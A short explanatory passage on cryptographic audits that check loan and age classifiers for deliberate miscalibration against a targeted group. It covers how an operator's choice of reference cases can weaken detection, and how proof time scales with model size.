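The audit works only if the reference cases include enough people from the targeted group, and the auditor may not know which group that is. Detection got worse as Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the group from the reference set. An operator who supplies the reference cases could leave those people out. A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, because many models are poorly calibrated without any deliberate manipulation. A passed audit protects applicants only if the operator uses the audited model for its real decisions.

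The proofs take longer for larger models. At the reported speeds on a laptop, an audit with 9,000 loan applications would take about an hour. The age classifier is a much larger network and would take an estimated 333 seconds per photograph, or about 18 days for a reference set of 4,741. The method is practical for the small models that often handle tabular data such as loan applications, but large image models would need smaller reference sets or many computers in parallel.
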